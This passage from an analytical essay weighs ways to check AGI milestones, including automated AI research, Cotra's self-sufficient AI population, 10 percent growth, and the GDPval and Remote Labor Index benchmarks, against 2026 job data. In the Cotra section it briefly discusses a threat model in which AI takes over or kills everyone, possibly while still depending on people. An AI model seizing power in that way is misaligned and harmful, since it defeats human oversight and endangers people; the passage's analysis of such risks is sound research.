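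Moral status is the hardest milestone to check. It doesn't depend on a list of tasks, but there is no agreed test for consciousness, so a claim that a system had reached this milestone might start a longer dispute than a claim of AGI. Adaptability is easier to check because testers can compare systems with new recruits. But they still have to choose the jobs, as with superhuman adaptable intelligence, and decide whether "as adaptable" means learning in as few days, from as few examples or at as low a cost.

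Toner also likes vivid outcomes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Statisticians could easily tell whether that had happened, without relying on a list of tasks. But a government that waited for it would act very late.

### Fully automated AI research

Automated research looks like the most practical of Toner's milestones, because companies already measure it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale, from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. Anthropic estimates that over 90 percent of its work is at AL3, "AI collaborates", or above. By November 2026, its AI system Claude was writing over 90 percent of the code the company added to its codebase.

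*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites another Anthropic estimate, that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. This is lower than the 90 percent figure mainly because the two measures allow different amounts of human involvement.

This affects a proposal by Sarma and colleagues, who want governments to state in advance which events would make them revise their plans. One example is the point at which AI systems have "substantially automated" more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic has passed that point if collaboration counts, but it was about halfway there in August if AI has to do the work with only high-level supervision. A government that adopted this trigger without choosing a level of automation wouldn't know whether to act.

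Requiring research to be "fully" automated, or 100 percent, leaves room for argument, because someone at the company will still decide how much to spend and which products to build, and it is unclear whether those decisions are part of research. The list of research tasks also changes. When machines write all the code, researchers spend their time choosing experiments and judging results, so AI could do everything on the 2023 list while the researchers were as busy as ever.

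Counting effort doesn't help either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026, so AI accounted for 85 percent of all workdays. The remaining 15 percent could be a formality or could be essential to making the rest useful.

An experiment would be more informative. Suppose a company's models become 10 percent more efficient each month, and it then sends its researchers on leave for six months. Research would be almost fully automated if the models kept improving at 9 percent a month, whatever the remaining tasks were called, but not if the rate fell to 2 percent. Few companies would risk falling behind their competitors to find out, and six months may be too short, because the models could still be improving through ideas the researchers left behind. Without such an experiment,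 outsiders have to rely on the companies' own ratings.

The evidence so far is mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that the best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, and describes an automated pipeline that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. In some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even then, people might still decide which projects are worth months of work.

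Researchers already disagree about a closely related idea. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2 percent said that AI able to speed up its own development with little human involvement already exists, while 35 percent expected it in 3 to 25 years. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" seems to be becoming vague too.

### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra gives a more detailed account of AI that no longer needs people. She proposes watching for a set of AI systems, chips, power supplies, factories and robots that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She tries to avoid the term "AGI" because people lose interest in the phrases used to define it, such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", and interpret them very differently.

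The physical world determines what the machines have to do to reach her milestone, so it needs no list of valuable tasks, no wages and no comparison group. The machines would have to repair power stations and replace worn-out parts to stay switched on, and they would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings to multiply. If they found a simpler way to make computers, some of these tasks would become unnecessary, and nobody would have to revise the definition.

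Unlike most definitions of AGI, it also requires deployment as well as capability. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the machines might not survive suddenly losing everyone who knew how to run them. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage. She expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own operations within a couple of years of the technology becoming good enough, and thinks that anyone who doesn't expect this really disagrees with her about the future. The drawback is that a forecast of this event combines two predictions, so someone who gives a late date may doubt that AI will be capable soon, or only that factories will adopt it quickly.

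The definition has borderline cases, though fewer than AGI has. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people help here and there, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. "Indefinitely" also needs a limit, since no civilisation has proved that it can last for ever. Her forecast refers to machines that could probably keep going for centuries.

Checking is the main difficulty, because the full test would require everyone to die. Engineers could try smaller versions, for example by closing a mine, a chip factory and a power station to people for a year. But a site that began with five years of spare parts could pass this test and still be certain to stop later. The test would also have to cover the suppliers' suppliers, since a chip factory depends on thousands of products from elsewhere. Failure would be easier to establish than success. If engineers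 had to enter the factory every week to fix a machine that no robot could fix, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient.

Early in 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and machines that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop working. She notes that AI might take power while still depending on people for some physical work, so the milestone could come too late to serve as a warning, even for her purpose.

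Cotra's milestone is even less suitable for questions about employment. A machine could be better than any person at every valuable cognitive task while human electricians still kept the data centres running. Most office workers might have lost their jobs by then, but the milestone would still be years away. The milestone could also be reached without AGI in the economic sense. A population of machines that was good at mining, building and making chips but hopeless at law, teaching and medicine could sustain itself without outperforming people at most paid work.

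## Whether AGI would show in jobs and output

If a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, employers would have a strong motive to use it. The effects should then appear in figures that researchers and governments already collect. Under the economic definition, four quantities matter most:

- the share of paid projects that a system completes acceptably
- wages, especially for work that the system can do
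- the labour share
- the growth of output

The share of projects measures capability directly, while wages, the labour share and growth also depend on how widely AI is adopted. People who agree that AGI would have these effects disagree about whether the effects would take months or decades to appear.

### Growth of 10 percent

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he gave little weight to companies' own declarations of AGI. He proposed judging by whether the world economy was growing at about 10 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

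This benchmark needs no list of tasks, and no company can meet it by training a model on the test. But it could easily miss AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) write in *AGI is not a milestone* that annual growth averaged less than 3 percent during the Industrial Revolution, so the benchmark would have missed that too. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth far below 10 percent even if machines surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. If they are right, AGI could exist for decades without meeting Nadella's benchmark.

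Fast growth can have other causes. China's economy grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so sustained world growth of 10 percent would be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened. The absence of such growth is only weak evidence that AGI doesn't exist.

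### Why a declaration of AGI might not matter

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay after the release of OpenAI's o3 model, which some commentators called AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal once a bomb exploded, and the effects on the world were immediate. They think AGI will lack both properties. Their economic argument has roughly these steps:

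1. Reaching a milestone calls for action only if it brings, or reliably predicts, a change in the world.
2. No level of capability brings a sudden change in AI's effects.
3. The economic effects come through diffusion, which takes decades.
4. The size of those effects depends on products, laws and organisations that don't yet exist when a company releases a system.
5. Therefore, a company's declaration that it has built AGI calls for no action from businesses or governments.

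The evidence on technological jumps mostly supports the second step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that single advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare, and it counts around five verified examples. Some people expect AGI to be an exception because its owner could immediately make a huge number of copies, but AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy and that new copies usually replace something only slightly worse.

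Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for abrupt jumps in AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an American database of occupations. Over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers showed broad, continuous improvement and little sign of such jumps.

But a gradual improvement in ability can change a job suddenly. A lorry that needs its driver for only one minute in every hour saves hardly any wages, but removing the need for that last minute saves all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect different industries to cross such thresholds at very different times, which would smooth out the total effect. That is plausible if each job depends on a different missing ability. If many jobs depend on the same one, such as remembering a client's instructions for months, they could change together. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI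 which improves its own successors might cause sudden changes, but point out that a system could be AGI without being able to do this.

For the third step, they cite electricity, computing and the internet. Companies had to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments had to settle what the law would allow. They think AGI might eventually produce growth of 10 percent, but they are unsure because growth depends on the slowest sector and a lack of discoveries is not the main thing holding science back.

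The fourth step leads them to object to OpenAI's charter. They argue that outperforming people at most valuable work is a property of the world, so testing a system for it in a laboratory would be a "category error". For example, a medical researcher needs to run experiments on people, and society shouldn't let an AI system do this on its own, however capable it is. But as with prescribing drugs, a system may be able to do work that it isn't allowed to do. They are more convincing when they make the practical point that nobody can be sure how a system will cope with real workplaces until people use it in many of them.

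The conclusion doesn't follow even if every step about diffusion is right, because slow effects can call for early action. Suppose a government learned that machines could do most of today's work and that employers would take 25 years to adopt them. A child starting school now would spend most of her career in the resulting economy, so the government would have good reason to reconsider what she should study. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason to ignore a company's announcement that it has achieved AGI. The company has enormous incentives to make the announcement and many definitions to choose from.

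### Whether AGI could do the work of adoption

One reply to the historical argument is that AGI could do the work of adoption. A system that did every valuable cognitive task better than people could write the software, plan the reorganisation and teach the staff, whereas people had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors. The history of earlier technologies may therefore be a poor guide to AGI.

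The reply works for only some delays. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to fit a new system to its records and six months to follow patients in a safety trial. AGI might cut the 12 months to two weeks, but it couldn't shorten the follow-up, so adoption would take about six and a half months instead of 18. Legislators might also refuse permission, and customers might not trust the system, however well it argued its case. But a new insurance company that used machines from the start would have no staff to retrain and could take customers from older firms that adapted slowly.

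In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan argues that AI systems have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and customers don't want to be experimented on. A research tool that writes a bad paragraph does little harm, but an AI travel agent that books the wrong flight costs somebody money. He therefore expects these constraints to limit the speed of AI development as well as adoption.

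Cotra asked whether training in games, programming and simulations might transfer to such jobs. She suggested that current systems lack one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once those abilities reach human level, the systems might become reliable without years of practice in each job. If she is right, much of the delay that Narayanan expects would disappear, though this is a weaker claim than saying AGI would manage its own adoption. Narayanan agreed that the delay is "not logically required" and is only the outcome he thinks most likely.

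Cotra and Narayanan also differ about where to look for AGI's effects. Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, so the rest of the world will see little change and then a lot at once. Narayanan expects gradual effects whatever happens inside the companies. Cotra said they were asking different questions, because the last job to be automated might be in a cautious, heavily regulated profession, while the first drastic consequences might appear somewhere else. National statistics are better suited to Narayanan's question because they average over everyone.

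Narayanan named several observations that would change his mind:

- a system that learns a real-world job almost entirely in a laboratory
- an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell
- a general personal assistant that books flights and sends emails well enough for people to want it
- AI companies letting their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money

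Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* has since reported METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. This fits Cotra's concern about effects that begin inside the companies. But researchers could work nearly twice as fast while still making all the important decisions, so the speedup doesn't show the kind of deference Narayanan had in mind.

### Two tests on paid work

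Researchers can give a system paid work and compare the result with a professional's without waiting for the system to be widely adopted. In October 2025, OpenAI published one such test in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published another in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
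|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by experts | 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers |
| Typical product | reports, spreadsheets, slides | designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders | experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work | three evaluators, who decide by majority |
| A system succeeds if | its work is as good as the expert's, or better | a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's |
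| Best score at launch | 47.6 percent (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5 percent (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9 percent | 6.3 percent |

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations for GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American output. Within each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. The experts who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to reply to a question about a savings plan. The scores come from 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took graders over an hour.

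The grading was only partly blind, because experts could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. Two human graders agreed 71 percent of the time, so many of the judgements were close. The 84.9 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 includes ties, so the model did better than an expert on a smaller share of tasks.

For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers supplied the client's instructions, the necessary files and the work they had delivered. The median project cost $200. Evaluators knew which version was the professional's, so they might have judged the AI's more harshly. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. But nearly all the AI's attempts failed, and two people who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time.

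The best score on the index has risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

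Better testing conditions account for part of the rise since 2025. The first systems had an hour and little suitable software. By July, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The index also covers only 240 projects. If these were a random sample of similar work, chance alone could move a score of 41.3 percent by about six points in either direction.

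Between the launch of the index and the release of Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the best score doubled about every three and a half months. Fable 5.2 then nearly doubled it again in seven weeks, faster than the earlier trend. But the jump equals a few months of progress at the earlier rate, far below the ten years AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

Steady improvement at the parts of a project can also produce a rapid rise in completed projects. Suppose a project has 30 details, and a mistake in any of them makes it unacceptable. A system that gets each detail right 90 percent of the time, independently, would complete about 4 percent of projects. At 97 percent per detail, it would complete about 40 percent.

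### Why the same system gets 85 percent and 6 percent

The simplest explanation for GPT-5.5's very different scores is that the tests contain different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, and models were much worse at producing images, animations and 3D designs.

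The Center for AI Safety found that models' success didn't fall as the time a person needed rose, which suggests that the longer projects in the index don't help explain the gap. Models completed in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Scores also depend on the software available and the method of grading. Brand and Burnham point out that the early systems ran on Linux, so they couldn't use Photoshop and had to use weaker substitutes. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open and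 inspect the 3D file to notice this.

Neither score estimates how much of the economy AI can automate. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, and it leaves out teamwork, conversations with clients and anything that takes months to evaluate. The share of projects a system completes can also differ from their share of the total price. At launch, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, which accounted for 1.2 percent of the total price. Completing half the projects would therefore not show that a system met the charter's standard of "most" valuable work.

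Both tests also give the system complete instructions, whereas employees often have to find out what their employer wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. Brand and Burnham expect that systems that score highly would change jobs without abolishing them, because people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

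### Productivity, adoption and jobs in 2026

Software is a good place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. At the upper estimate, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

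Narayanan and Kapoor's view offers one explanation, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. But some of the extra code may belong to unfinished products or have little value. Following the same projects for a few years would help tell these two apart, because only the unfinished work should eventually lead to releases.

Adoption across the economy is slower. The US Census Bureau's survey found 22 percent of firms using AI in July 2026, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach 50 percent in early 2031. The share doesn't measure how much work AI does, because a firm that uses it only for a weekly newsletter counts as much as one that uses it for everything.

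The clearest sign in employment is among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in an August 2026 update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. A relative gap doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. The gap would be 19 percent if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while other employment stayed at 100, or if exposed employment stayed at 100 while other employment grew to about 123.

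The cause is harder to establish than the gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in technology. The original 2025 study compared workers within the same firms, which controls for causes that affect a whole firm equally but not for those that affect particular occupations, such as earlier overhiring of junior programmers. If AI is responsible, the gap should grow most in the occupations where AI systems improve most, including those outside technology.

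Freelance work should react faster than employment, because a client who no longer needs help can stop posting jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's management told investors AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index falls in that range. According to outside counts, entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for all postings. In 2025, writing jobs fell by 32 percent and translation jobs by 20 percent.

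Other freelance work is growing. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13 percent, which implies that total spending in the category grew by about 65 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work. The finding is still compatible with falling income per contract, since AI projects can have larger budgets than other projects even as their average budget falls.

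A fall in postings on one platform may also mean that clients have gone to a competitor or hired permanent staff. Self-employment can also fall for reasons other than AI. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed workers than a year earlier, mainly because the authorities had tightened checks on whether firms were wrongly treating employees as self-employed. The number of young self-employed people in creative and language occupations fell from 13,000 to 11,000, but the Dutch statistics office doesn't say whether AI played a part.

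### Three situations that can look alike

Low growth and high employment are compatible with there being no AGI, with an AGI that few people have adopted, and with a widely used AGI whose benefits do not appear in the statistics. Other measures can help tell these situations apart.

| Measure | No AGI | AGI that few people use | AGI in wide use, benefits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a broad, fresh sample of paid work | limited | high | high |
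| Share of working hours in which people use it | low or high | low | high |
| Wages and jobs in exposed occupations | may change | little change | probably change |
| Measured growth | may be normal | may be normal | may be normal |

Economic statistics can leave out benefits because they value output at market prices. If a million people stop paying lawyers $300 each and get equally good advice from a free AI system, the measured output of legal services falls by $300 million. Employees can also hide benefits by using AI to finish a day's work in two hours without telling their employer.

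Such effects would probably still show up somewhere. Lawyers would lose income even if their former clients' gains didn't appear in national output. Mazeika and colleagues also propose measuring *autoflation*, the fall in the cost of completing their fixed set of projects when each goes to the cheapest human or machine that can do it. If all projects cost $200 and a machine could do half of them for $20 each, the average cost would fall to $110, a drop of 45 percent. Like a fixed task list, this measure still includes work after it has become cheap.

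The labour share is a much slower signal. Even in the rapid scenario, economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected it to fall by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points a year. Nobody could confidently attribute so small a change in a single year to AI, because recessions and changes in company profits also affect it.

Of the measures discussed here, only capability tests could directly distinguish the absence of AGI from slow adoption, but they depend on the definition of AGI as well as on the sample. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He noted that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A system could meet his definition and be in use everywhere without taking over most jobs, so a modest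 effect on employment wouldn't prove that it failed to meet the definition.

An experiment could test the economic definition more directly. Researchers could give a system to a varied, randomly chosen sample of firms, pay for its installation and obtain any legal exemptions it needed. If people still had to do most of the work after two years, slow adoption would be a poor explanation for the missing effects on jobs and output. But it would explain them if the system did most of the work better than the staff while similar firms outside the experiment had hardly changed.
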